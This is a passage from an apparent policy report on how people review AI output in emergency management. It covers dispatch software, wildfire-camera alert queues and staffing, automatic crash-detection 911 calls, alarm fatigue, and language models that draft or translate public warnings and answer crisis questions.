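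People also do things that these experiments don't measure, such as using local knowledge that the software lacks and working when it fails. Copenhagen's software missed a quarter of all calls because of a server problem, and dispatchers answered them as usual. An agency may need people who can do the work themselves, even if they are mediocre at correcting the software.

These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't answer Green's main point. A county that keeps dispatchers as a backup should say so, instead of claiming that the dispatchers will catch the software's errors. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and meeting it needn't be expensive. Public approval is harder to organise, but a county can seek it before the flood season.

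One objection to Elish is that someone has to answer for a decision, and that staff who could never be blamed might become careless. This is fair when a dispatcher had the time, information and authority to act differently. When they didn't, the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever set the staffing, deadline or threshold. Recording the queue length and the time available with each approval would help distinguish these cases.

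### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is best for dividing the work so that people and software each do what they are better at. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the person or software was better alone. This is only an association, and the 2024 analysis included just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In Marsh County, dividing the work might mean that the software searches every call for signs of cardiac arrest while the dispatcher questions the caller.

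The next step is to train reviewers on the software's known errors. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that practice should include the correct answer after each case, and in Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues regretted not giving dispatchers more education. A later Danish study, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found that the cardiac arrest software often missed cases when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Dispatchers can practise on recordings of such calls. The training will need updating whenever the supplier changes the model.

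Some experimental evidence supports giving reviewers more time to decide. There is less evidence for giving them authority to reject the machine's output, though it is hard to see how review could work without it. The Copenhagen dispatchers had full authority to ignore alerts and sometimes ignored correct ones. Without training or feedback, reviewers with this authority may accept fewer of the machine's errors but reject more of its correct outputs.

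Showing reviewers how confident the software is has done little to help them catch its errors. The Swedish software marked its recommendations as high or low confidence. The high-confidence recommendations were correct 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%. Yet dispatchers followed them at nearly the same rate, 81.7% and 80.3%. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect from showing confidence. An agency will probably get more out of confidence scores by building them into the procedure, for example by giving reviewers more time for low-confidence cases.

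Whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the advice is less clear. Judging first should reduce automation bias, given the research on people who had little time to look at the case beforehand. But someone who has already committed to an answer may be harder to persuade when the software is right. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This doesn't show whether clinicians should write down their own answer first. Judging first also takes time, so it suits a sample of cases, like the ten requests an hour that Marsh County's supervisor ranks without seeing the model's order.

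Adding a second reviewer can help or do harm, depending on how the two reviewers' answers are combined. The table uses the good software and the reviewer from the first table, and assumes that a second, equally good reviewer judges each case independently.

| Invented example, 1,000 recommendations | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
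| One reviewer | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 8 | 93 | 101 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 32 | 2 | 34 |

Letting either of two people reject a recommendation catches the most wrong ones but produces twice as many total errors as the software alone. Requiring both to reject it produces the fewest total errors but lets 32 wrong recommendations through. An agency can use different rules for raising and lowering a call's priority. One dispatcher could raise it alone, because delay can kill, while lowering it would require a second person.

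Real reviewers are less independent than this. They hear the same unclear call, and according to Hildt, the dispatchers and the software in Copenhagen tended to miss the same patients. The second reviewer may also defer to the first, so they should at least not see the first one's answer. When two reviewers disagree about a call, that is useful to know, because the call is probably hard for the software too. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which a language model agreed with paramedics on 76.5% of ambulance priorities, and on 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous.

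### Measuring the county's own reviewers

Marsh County can't predict from the experiments how well its own dispatchers will do, but it can test them on saved calls whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it has 12 dispatchers, and each reviews 46 saved calls with the software's recommendations attached, 8 of which are wrong. At two minutes a call, each dispatcher would need about an hour and a half.

Together, the dispatchers would review 96 wrong recommendations and 456 right ones. If they corrected 60% of the wrong ones and rejected 5% of the right ones, the county would know *c* to within about 10 percentage points and *r* to within about 2. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one dispatcher's answers tend to resemble each other.

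Dispatchers will probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would on the job. They know they are being watched, and about one recommendation in six is wrong, so they have more reason to stay alert than on a night when the software is nearly always right. It would help to spread the test calls over several weeks of quiet shifts and to run some at the end of a night shift with a 10-second limit. The county should never plant false requests in the live queue, where they could delay help for a real caller.

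The county can then put its own *c* and *r* into the formula. If review adds errors, the county could limit single reviewers to moving calls up, train them on the calls they got wrong, or stop telling residents that a person checks the software's mistakes.

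## Keeping AI output within what staff can check

A reviewer who catches 60% of the software's mistakes in a quiet test will probably catch fewer with 80 alerts waiting. Software that checks thousands of pictures an hour can produce a queue that long even if it is rarely wrong. An agency therefore needs to limit the number of alerts as well as the error rate.

### How one error in 10,000 fills a shift

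Suppose a state has 1,000 wildfire cameras, and software checks one picture from each camera for smoke every minute, or 1.44 million pictures a day. Even if only one in 10,000 pictures without a fire sets off an alert (a false-positive rate of 0.01%), staff get about 144 false alarms a day. If six fires start within view of the cameras each day and the software detects 90% of them, staff also get an average of 5.4 correct alerts. That makes about 149 alerts a day, of which 3.6% are for real fires (the software's precision). Reviewing them at three minutes each takes about 7.5 hours, roughly one person's shift.

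On a dusty day with ten times as many false alarms, precision falls to 0.4% and review takes about 72 hours of staff time, enough to keep three people working round the clock.

Finding more of the fires would hardly improve precision, because the base rate is only six fires in 1.44 million checks. If the software found all six, its precision on the ordinary day would rise only to 4%. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall below four in a million.

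The example ignores how long fires and fog banks stay in view. A fire is visible for many minutes, so the software gets several chances to detect it. A fog bank also stays in view and can set off an alert every minute, so false alarms tend to come in clusters.

Even so, 7.5 hours is far less staff time than having people watch the cameras would take. If one person could watch 20 feeds, the state would need 50 people on duty at all times, or 1,200 staff hours a day.

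### Why the queue grows before staff are fully busy

A reviewer who takes three minutes per alert can handle 20 an hour. One might expect no queue to form until 20 arrive, but alerts come at irregular intervals. Several may arrive together after ten minutes of nothing, and the reviewer can't save up the idle time. In the simplest model with one reviewer,

average wait = review time × load ÷ (1 − load),

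where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the alerts take up.

| Alerts an hour | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

For a reviewer who can check 20 alerts an hour, an increase from 16 to 19 alerts an hour makes the average wait almost five times as long. A backlog of ten alerts takes about two and a half hours to clear at 16 an hour (80% load), but about ten hours at 19 (95% load), because the reviewer then finishes only one more alert an hour than arrives.

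The model assumes that alerts arrive independently of each other and that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly three minutes, waits would be half as long. Clusters of alerts make waits longer, which a daily average would not show. On the ordinary day, the reviewer's load is only 31% and the average wait should be under a minute and a half. But if half of the day's alerts arrive at 25 an hour during three foggy hours around dawn, 15 are waiting by the end, and the last of them waits 45 minutes.

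When staff are busy, small savings in review time greatly shorten waits. At 19 alerts an hour, cutting the review from 3 minutes to 2.5 reduces the average wait from 57 minutes to 9.5. Sharing a queue also shortens waits. If four counties each have one reviewer who is busy 75% of the time, alerts wait nine minutes on average, compared with about a minute and a half if the same four reviewers share a single queue.

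### Wildfire cameras and the people who screen them

California's camera network, ALERTCalifornia, is busier than the one in the example. Rogers, in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*, counts 1,211 cameras, each of which makes a full turn every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per turn. The system processes more than 7 million images a day, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article from Microsoft, which helped improve the software. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would produce 700 false alarms a day, which would take 35 hours to review.

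The software draws a red box around possible smoke, and staff at a command centre decide whether it is a fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023). Staff used to watch feeds from several high-risk areas, but now they need to look only when the software flags something. Phillip SeLegue of Cal Fire, California's fire agency, says in the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* that trained staff review every alert.

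In the first two months of Cal Fire's 2023 pilot, the system flagged 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and 77 of them (60%) were fires. That rate is far better than 3.6%, but it covers only incidents that nobody had phoned in yet, and it may leave out alerts that staff dismissed at a glance. Rogers reports that in 2024 the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's area, 636 of them before any 911 call. Security Today (2026) reports about 3,600 detections over a more recent 12-month period, more than half of them before a call. Part of this increase could come from a different way of counting.

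The cameras find fires early, especially at night and in remote places. None of these reports includes the number of alerts staff dismissed, so an outsider can't work out the precision or the workload. An agency buying such a system should ask the supplier for the number of dismissed alerts per camera on an average day and on the worst day of the year.

In Arizona, human analysts also check alerts before firefighters hear about them. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes how a camera belonging to the utility Arizona Public Service detected a fire in a national forest in March 2026. Analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the utility and the state's forest service. Crews contained the fire at under 7 acres. A meteorologist at the utility says the technology notifies staff an average of about 45 minutes before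 the first 911 call.

Human screeners also miss fires, though the best evidence for this is old. *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) tested camera systems in Australia. In two of them, software flagged possible smoke and operators decided what to report. The operators screened out every false alarm. But when the company behind one system, FireWatch, later reviewed its records, it found that operators had dismissed the software's alerts for 10 of 16 unreported fires.

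Today's software is much better, so the 10 in 16 figure is a poor guide to current miss rates. But an agency that receives only confirmed alerts still can't tell whether the screeners are dismissing real fires. It should get a record of the dismissed alerts and compare them with the fires that people later reported by phone.

### Phones that call for help by themselves

In September 2022, Apple added crash detection to its new iPhones and watches. When the sensors register something like a severe car crash, the phone sounds an alarm and starts a countdown. If the owner doesn't cancel, it calls the emergency number and plays a recorded message with the location. Skiers fall and stop suddenly, and often can't hear or feel a phone under layers of clothing.

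Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated 911 calls from four ski areas over one December weekend, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). None was an emergency. Grand County was getting 20 to 30 a day. Matt Richtel of the *New York Times* spent a Sunday morning at the Summit County centre, where 11 of 30 calls were automatic crash calls. If nobody answered when the dispatchers called back, a sheriff's sergeant would phone and text the device's owner, then ask the ski patrol to look.

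These steps take time. The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, where one dispatcher works at a time, estimated that 155 false calls had taken nearly 30 staff hours, according to FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. That is almost 12 minutes per call. At that rate, the 185 calls Summit County received from 13 to 22 January would have taken about three and a half hours a day.

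It is unclear whether Apple's changes worked. Summit County's sheriff said that the first software update made no difference. Apple sent four employees to watch the dispatchers for a day. The version FOX 29 describes waits 10 seconds, counts down for another 10 and makes loud whooping sounds. MacRumors (2023) noted that nobody yet knew whether the updates had reduced false calls and that many users had not installed them. A fair test would compare calls per skier over two winters.

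A similar problem with Apple's watches in 2018 was over by that summer, according to a recollection in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023). Calls from skiers would have stopped by then even if Apple had done nothing.

From late December, Grand County's sheriff had his dispatchers ignore crash calls from the slopes if nobody was on the line. He reasoned that none had been real and that a passer-by would normally phone if someone was hurt. This saved work, but it could leave an unconscious person who was skiing alone without help. Nor do 71 calls without an emergency prove that such calls are never real. By the rule for tests with no misses, they show only that fewer than about 4% are. In the invented wildfire example, staff review every alert even though only 3.6% are real.

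The sheriff was right to limit the rule to the slopes, because in the same weeks two phones called the Vail dispatch centre at the same moment and both owners had been in a car crash.

Accidental 911 calls also happen outside ski towns. *Oregon's 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) reports that rise over a single year. A state official linked the latest increase to emergency features on Android phones. Skiers with older iPhones called 911 by holding down the side and volume buttons through their pockets, probably while trying to turn their music down.

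In all these cases, a company chose the threshold and public dispatchers had to handle the false alarms. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, suggested that Apple set up its own call centre. A phone maker that had to staff one would have a strong reason to reduce false calls. An official at the National Emergency Number Association instead held owners responsible for turning the feature off before they ski. This relies on thousands of people remembering to turn it off, and then to turn it back on before they drive home.

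### Alarm fatigue and information overload

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. Most of the research on it comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound all day. In the wildfire example, a reviewer looks at about 27 false alarms for every real fire. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 96% of the time, so an agency should measure the share of real fires that its reviewers forward.

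There is less evidence from emergency services. Dummer told Richtel that the crash calls threatened to desensitise her dispatchers, but she had not measured this effect. In Copenhagen, the many false alerts may be one reason dispatchers did not act on some correct ones, though nobody has tested this.

Correct alerts can be tiring too. In the Australian trial, the rules required operators to report every fire, including farmers burning stubble. Staff at one control centre found these frequent alerts intrusive. The centre needed a list of permitted burns so that the software could leave them out. A better model would not have helped, because the fires were real.

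Ignoring some alerts can be sensible, but an agency should decide openly which ones to ignore. Grand County's rule was risky, but residents and skiers could object to it. A tired dispatcher who stops following up silent calls creates the same risk without anyone else knowing.

Staff in an emergency operations centre face a different kind of overload, because most of the information they receive is true but hard to put together. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (Pak and Mostafavi, 2025) uses a model with three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. AI tools mostly add to the first level. Ten new feeds give three officials more flooded roads and power cuts to notice, but the officials still have to work out that one of those roads is the only way to deliver fuel to a hospital's generator.

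Pak and Mostafavi recommend protecting staff from overload, but they support this with argument rather than measurements. Utkar (2026) similarly writes in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that teams often have more information than they can analyse, and that even modest savings in sorting time were valuable during surges. Utkar works for Omdena, which builds AI tools for this kind of work. The bottleneck can be a single person, like the overloaded mapping specialist in Florida.

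Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) reports on a panel in the United Arab Emirates where the moderator asked what command centres should do when AI produces alerts faster than people can process them. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the country's National Operations Center, wanted systems to filter risks, automate low-level responses and leave decisions with serious consequences to people. This is reasonable, but every risk then goes through the filter first, so someone still has to check what it discards.

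### What each remedy costs

The table applies seven remedies to the dusty day, when 1,445 alerts arrive. The effects are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.

| Remedy | Review time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 hours | The queue keeps growing |
| Higher threshold that halves false alarms and cuts detection from 90% to 75% | 36 hours | Nearly one more missed fire a day |
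| Merging duplicates, with four alerts per dust cloud | 18 hours | A fire near a dust cloud may disappear into its alert |
| Ranking by consequence | 72 hours | Low-ranked alerts wait longest |
| Cap of 48 alerts an hour | 58 hours | Nobody looks at about 290 alerts |
| Checking one in ten of the 1,000 lowest-scoring alerts | 27 hours | Nobody looks at 900 alerts |
| Outside reviewers | 72 hours, by other people | Fees and less local knowledge |
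| Simpler format, one minute per alert | 24 hours | Less context for each decision |

Raising the alarm threshold is the easiest remedy, but it tends to miss the faintest smoke first. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set the thresholds of two detectors to catch 95% of pictures with fire or smoke. Both caught more than 99% of pictures that showed flames and smoke together, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Because faint smoke is often the first sign of a wildfire, an agency should ask for the detection rate on smoke alone. Lowering the threshold to catch everything would cause a great many false alarms, because a few of the pictures are so unclear.

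Requiring smoke to appear in several pictures in a row seems to miss fewer fires than applying stricter filters to single pictures. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), stricter single-picture filters cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. On video clips, where the system waited for the sign of fire to persist, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to one, and the system still detected 23 of 24 fires. With so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. Even the observed 4% would be far too high for a large network, since 1.44 million checks a day would produce 57,600 false alarms. Waiting for two more pictures would delay an alert in the example by only two minutes.

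Merging duplicates loses little information as long as staff can still open every picture in the group. Mori writes that ALERTCalifornia's software compares camera angles before it sends an alert. A second view should rule out many false alarms, such as those caused by a smudge on one lens. But an agency shouldn't require a second view, because some canyons may be visible to only one camera.

Ranking alerts determines which ones wait but doesn't reduce the work of checking them. A natural starting formula multiplies the chance of a fire by the harm it could do. A 2% chance of a fire that would do 1,000 units of harm scores 20, and a 20% chance of one that would do 10 units scores 2, so the less likely fire comes first. However, if the formula measures harm by the number of homes nearby, remote fires go to the bottom of the queue. Cameras are most useful for these fires because nobody else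 is likely to report them, so the formula should also include how long it would take for someone to phone. Utkar warns of a related mistake with risk scores, which can look low in districts with little data. These districts need a closer look and should not be ranked lower because of those scores.

A cap on alerts protects reviewers, but without a rule for which alerts to drop, it acts as a hidden threshold. If the software dropped alerts at random to stay under 48 an hour on the dusty day, it would drop about one real fire. It should drop the lowest-ranked alerts instead, and a supervisor should be able to find out how many it dropped and where.

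Sampling shows how well the software is working but does little to protect anyone. If one real fire is among the 1,000 lowest-scoring alerts, checking 100 of them at random misses it nine times out of ten. If one day's sample of 100 contains no fires, the remaining 900 alerts could still contain more than 20. After 30 such days, the agency could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 low-scoring alerts is real.

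Outside reviewers suit agencies that can't staff a night shift. Pano AI, whose customers include Arizona Public Service, charges around $50,000 a year per camera, including the services of a centre that is open round the clock, Pineda and Peterson report. At that price, 1,000 cameras would cost about $50 million a year. A centre that serves several states can move reviewers to wherever the alerts are, unless a regional dust storm hits most of its customers at once. A contract should state how many reviewers the centre will have on its worst day and require that they be given local information. California's software reported steam from a geothermal field as smoke until its makers corrected it, a mistake that someone from the area would have recognised immediately.

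Alerts in a simpler format take less time to review. ALERTCalifornia shows the estimated location and the software's confidence. A reviewer could also get the picture from five minutes earlier, a list of permitted burns nearby and a single question, "Is this smoke?" Reviewers who work this fast may accept more of the software's mistakes, as rushed participants did in the experiment Domfeh and Dancy describe.

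An agency should probably start by merging alerts and simplifying their format. Together these changes would cut review time for the dusty day from 72 hours to about 6, and a person would still look at every group of alerts. If the queue still grows, the agency can try remedies that leave some alerts unread.

### When a summary adds to the checking

A language model can condense many reports into one page, but whether this saves overloaded staff time depends on how they check the page.

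Suppose an emergency operations centre gets 100 field reports in an hour, and each takes a minute to read. An AI summary of them has 20 statements and takes two minutes to read. If each statement links to the report it came from, an official can check each one in a minute, so reading and checking the summary takes 22 minutes. Without links, the official has to search for each source. If searching and checking take four minutes per statement, the total is 82 minutes, compared with 100 for reading all the reports.

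This check covers only what the summary contains. If the model left out the one report of a collapsed care home, staff can be sure of finding the omission only by reading all 100 reports, in which case the summary has added two minutes to their work. They could search the reports for words such as "trapped" or read ten at random, but a random ten would have only a one in ten chance of including that one.

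Summaries can also move the checking to other people. If the planning chief checks the page and signs it, five departments can use it after 22 minutes of checking in total. If nobody signs it and each department checks it separately, they spend 110 minutes between them, about as long as an analyst would have needed to read everything and write the page by hand.

Frequent updates cause a similar problem. Checking a new summary every 15 minutes takes 88 minutes of work an hour, more than one person can do. If the software marks what has changed and only five statements are new each time, the total falls to 28 minutes.

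A summary is most useful for deciding which reports to read first, because a mistake then only delays the reading of a report. It saves no time when staff have to read the originals anyway. For example, Marsh County requires a dispatcher to read every rescue request within 15 minutes, so a summary of the requests could not shorten that work.

### How many reviewers to schedule and what to switch off first

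An agency can calculate how many reviewers it needs from two numbers it can measure during silent running: the number of alerts in a busy hour and the average minutes each one takes. The minutes should include callbacks and notes. Answering an automatic crash call takes seconds, but Cook County's calls took almost 12 minutes each once staff had followed them up. If the load is to stay at or below 80%,

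reviewers on duty = alerts an hour × minutes per alert ÷ (60 × 0.8), rounded up.

The table uses the wildfire network and assumes that all reviewers on duty share one queue.

| Conditions | Alerts an hour | Reviewers on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 6 | 1 | Under 1.5 minutes |
| Foggy dawn | 25 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Dusty day, average hour | 60 | 4 | 1.5 minutes |
| Dusty day, busiest hour | 90 | 6 | Under 1 minute |

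The 80% limit is too high for someone working alone, because alerts would wait 12 minutes on average. To keep the average wait under five minutes, a lone reviewer can take only about 12 alerts an hour, and nearly one alert in ten will still wait more than 15 minutes. The agency also has to schedule someone to cover during reviewers' breaks.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week. An employee on a 40-hour week works perhaps 33 hours after leave, sickness and training, so each seat needs about five people. Four permanent seats would need 20 people, which is hard to justify for a few dusty days a year. The state could employ five people for one permanent seat and keep a list of trained staff to call in when fog or dust is forecast.

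A county with a single emergency management employee can cover at most 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. It shouldn't buy a system that needs someone to review alerts at night unless a neighbouring county or an outside centre will do it.

Sometimes not enough people will turn up. If three reviewers face 90 alerts an hour for four hours, they finish 60 an hour and end up 120 behind, so a new alert waits two hours. The agency should decide beforehand what to switch off, and in what order:

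1. Messages that need no decision, such as routine summaries and status updates.
2. Repeat alerts about something a reviewer has checked in the past 15 minutes, unless it has grown.
3. In daytime, alerts from cameras that overlook towns, where residents usually phone in a fire quickly.
4. Alerts from cameras so full of dust that a person couldn't recognise smoke in the picture either.
5. Low-scoring alerts from the remaining cameras.

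Calls from people and high-scoring alerts from remote cameras with a clear view should stay on throughout.

Suppose three reviewers are on duty in an average hour of the dusty day, when 60 alerts arrive. At 80% load they can check 48, so the number of alerts has to fall by at least 12. If cameras over towns produce 18 of the 60, switching off alerts from those cameras leaves 42. This reduces the load to 70% and the average wait to under two minutes.

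The trigger should be something the supervisor can read off the screen. For example, the supervisor could take the next step on the list whenever the oldest unread alert is more than 15 minutes old, and reverse it once the queue has stayed short for half an hour. The map should use a different colour for every camera whose alerts are off, because an area without alerts otherwise looks like an area without fires. The supervisor should also tell fire crews in those areas that the alerts are off, as they may want to send up an aircraft or put someone in a lookout tower.

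## Using language models for warnings and public questions

Agencies are now trying language models to draft warnings and answer questions for people in danger. A dispatcher may notice if software ranks a rescue request badly, but a mistake in a public warning reaches thousands of phones at once, and most of the people reading it can't check it.

### What a good warning contains

A person reading a warning needs to know who sent it, what the hazard is, where it is, what to do and by when. Officials writing in a hurry often leave some of this out. In October 2026 the news site Grist quoted a New Mexico county's warning about flooding on the San Juan River: "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." It also listed McGee Park as open. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher in Albany, New York, used a model from the startup EM1 to rewrite the alert in a few seconds.

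| Part of the warning | County's alert | AI revision |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | San Juan County |
| Hazard | Breached banks, rising water | Rising floodwater |
| Place | Missing | Two blanks, for the location and the evacuation area |
| Action | Evacuate; McGee Park is open for people, pets and RVs | Leave for higher ground and keep out of floodwater; McGee Park is open for people and pets |
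| Time | "Now" | "Now" |
| Where to find updates | Missing | A blank |

The revision is clearly better. The blanks are also a strength, because the model didn't have the location and didn't invent one. But a tired official could send the message with "[location]" still in it, so the alerting software should refuse any text that contains square brackets.

Other faults are easier to overlook. The revision leaves out RVs, which matters to people who live in them. It adds "higher ground", although nothing in the original shows whether McGee Park is higher. Neither version includes the time it was issued, so a resident who finds the alert two hours later can't tell whether it still applies.

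A complete warning for Marsh County might read: "Marsh County Emergency Management, 2:10 p.m.: The Mill River is flooding Ferry Lane and Ash Road. If you are on either street, leave now by Route 9 north, which may flood by 3 p.m. Do not enter floodwater. Marsh High School is open for people, pets and RVs. Next update at 3 p.m. on Marsh Radio." This is about 300 characters, within the 360 that US phone alerts allow. A person had to supply every fact in the warning, though a model could have written the sentences.

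EM1's executives say their model is already better than almost any human emergency manager. Sutton isn't a fully independent judge either, since EM1 trained the model on her research. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none uses the model to automate weather alerts yet.

### The Isaias graphic

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October 2026 as a Category 2 storm, according to CBS News' *Isaias lashes Southeast after making landfall in the U.S* (2026). An emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to help him focus people on the risk to his county, then published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about it from a meteorologist. She told Grist that the AI had done what the manager wanted but the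 graphic "was not meteorologically accurate".

The manager needed to check each hazard on the graphic against current bulletins from the National Hurricane Center or the local National Weather Service office. Proofreading would not have caught the error. A hazard that isn't in any bulletin should stay off the graphic until a forecaster has confirmed it by phone. The mention of a sting jet was itself a reason to call, because forecasters mostly associate sting jets with storms outside the tropics.

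The check should cover the bulletin's time as well as its content. Before Isaias arrived, Mobile County's emergency manager, Mike Evans, told residents to rely on a trusted source such as the Weather Service, partly because a social media post could be 12 hours old (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*, 2026). A chatbot can also use old information, and its answer may not show this.

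The manager's wording may have contributed, since asking for something that will make people pay attention is partly asking for exaggeration. It's safer to give the model the official bulletin and ask it to make the text shorter and plainer.

### Why a novice is a weak safeguard

Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that AI would probably do better than an official whose only alert was 15 years ago. Other experts in the same article warn that an inexperienced official in a hurry won't know how to judge what a chatbot produces. Both claims are probably right, which means the officials who would gain most from a model's help with wording are also the least able to check whether the alert is accurate.

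Some evidence for this comes from translation. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, had ChatGPT translate an Australian government page about surviving earthquakes. They kept the passages that looked faulty and cut much of the rest, so their results make the translations look worse than they were overall. Students who spoke Spanish or Chinese then answered questions about the instructions in the text.

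The English page tells people not to use a doorway unless it is close by and they know it is strong. The Spanish version used the word for "door". Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood that they shouldn't shelter under the frame, while others thought they shouldn't open a door or walk through one. In Chinese, 66% understood the advice.

The students then received the English original and revised the translation. Only 13% of the Spanish speakers changed the dangerous doorway error. When ChatGPT later produced a correct version, 30% of those who had left the error alone called the change unjustified.

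These were students rather than professional translators, and the technology has since improved. By April 2025 ChatGPT got the doorway right without special instructions, though it still had trouble with "drop". The Chinese word it had chosen can mean lying face down, which is dangerous in an earthquake. It is unclear how many readers took it that way, because the paper's text describes 48% of the answers as including that position, while its table lists the same 48% as correct.

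Ayvazyan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the English wording. The slogan "Drop, cover and hold on" is memorable, but "drop" is vague even in English. They would put most of their effort into writing clearer originals, which also helps readers in every language.

### Checking a translation nobody in the office can read

The US National Weather Service has used AI translation for several years. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman et al., 2025) reports that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, used to spend 45 minutes to an hour translating a public hurricane advisory into Spanish. By 2023, they needed five to seven minutes. The software saves every sentence translation that a person has approved and reuses it, so forecasters only have to work on new sentences.

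In the pilot, forecasters had an hour to review and edit each translation before the system sent it out. Urgent warnings can now skip human review. The software uses approved sentences where it has them and translates the rest itself. There is a reasonable case for skipping review of a tornado warning, because many readers would otherwise get it in a language they don't understand well.

To check the National Weather Service's AI translations, a second model translates each message back into English and software scores the result against the original. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, a 2026 poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, describes this check as automatic for every translation. By then, 31 offices were issuing warnings in up to 12 languages.

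Back-translation lets an official who speaks only English look for mistakes. It would probably have exposed the Spanish doorway error, since the word "door" would have appeared in the English. It would probably have missed the Chinese error, because "get down" looks like a good version of "drop". It can also miss a loss of urgency. In a survey, Spanish speakers in the United States found *aviso*, the Weather Service's word for a warning, less urgent than *alerta* or *emergencia*.

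The measure used to score translations works poorly on short phrases. The Spanish machine translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human one, yet it scored 6.6 out of 100, where anything below 15 counts as bad. An official should therefore read the back-translation itself and treat a low score as a reason to check the translation more closely.

An agency also needs a backup in case its translation service stops. In April 2025 the Weather Service stopped translating warnings and told Ayvazyan and colleagues that a contract had lapsed. Their earlier work suggests that, because disasters repeat, an agency can write warning templates and have people translate them before the flood season. It then only has to fill in street names and times when it issues a warning.

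### Tests of warnings that AI wrote

Models can also write a warning directly in the reader's language. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) pairs 1,000 crisis events with warnings in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. A small model was trained on about 800 of these events and tested on another 100. In all five languages, its warnings were closer to the reference messages than those the same model produced before this training.

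The reference messages came from *CrisiText* (2025), a dataset of warnings written by another language model. Experts reviewed this sample and native speakers translated it, but a close match still doesn't prove that a warning is good. One native speaker per language also picked the best of three drafts for each of 50 events. The trained model wrote all three drafts, so these choices don't show whether any of them was fit to send or better than what an official would have written. Gonella and colleagues also cite research on 30 languages that found much worse translation into languages with few digital resources. Agencies may also lack reviewers for those languages.

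None of these tests measured whether more people would leave a flooded street. *MAS ALLÁ DE LAS PALABRAS*, Gaviria Pabon's dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, comes closer with a survey experiment on whether Spanish speakers understand and believe AI-translated storm alerts, but a survey doesn't measure whether people actually evacuate. A Natural Hazards Center article based on 25 interviews with Spanish speakers in the Tampa Bay area, a year after Hurricane Milton, found that many had felt unprepared despite efforts to provide more information in Spanish. Translation alone often doesn't address practical obstacles, such as a family's need for a bus if they don't have a car.

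### Answering questions from people in a crisis

An approver reviews a warning once, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks. Signpost, a project of the International Rescue Committee (IRC), gives people in crises local information in nearly 30 countries and 25 languages, mainly through websites and social media. Its staff also answer questions individually, which helps people but is hard to scale.

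The International Rescue Committee introduced AI in steps, and in early pilots a person reviewed replies before they went out. The software met the organization's quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%. At that rate, a worker who used to answer 10 questions an hour could answer about 17, and without review about four of those replies would fall short of the standards. Some might only be badly worded, but others could send a family to a closed office.

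The IRC then built a platform, Signpost AI, for making agents with narrow jobs. Staff define each agent's role, safety rules and the limits of what it may answer. Signpost also planned a risk assessment in the first half of 2025 to help managers decide whether to let AI reply to people directly. The IRC has since piloted agents in eight countries, mostly to support staff but in some places to communicate directly with users. All these results come from the IRC itself, which describes the work as unfinished.

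The IRC wants its agents to recognise their limits and to reply directly only where they have proved reliable. An organisation that copies the approach has to turn this into rules for handing a conversation to a caseworker. A chatbot for flood victims in Marsh County could hand over whenever:

- the person mentions an injury, rising water, violence or a missing relative
- the question is about that person's own case, such as whether they qualify for aid
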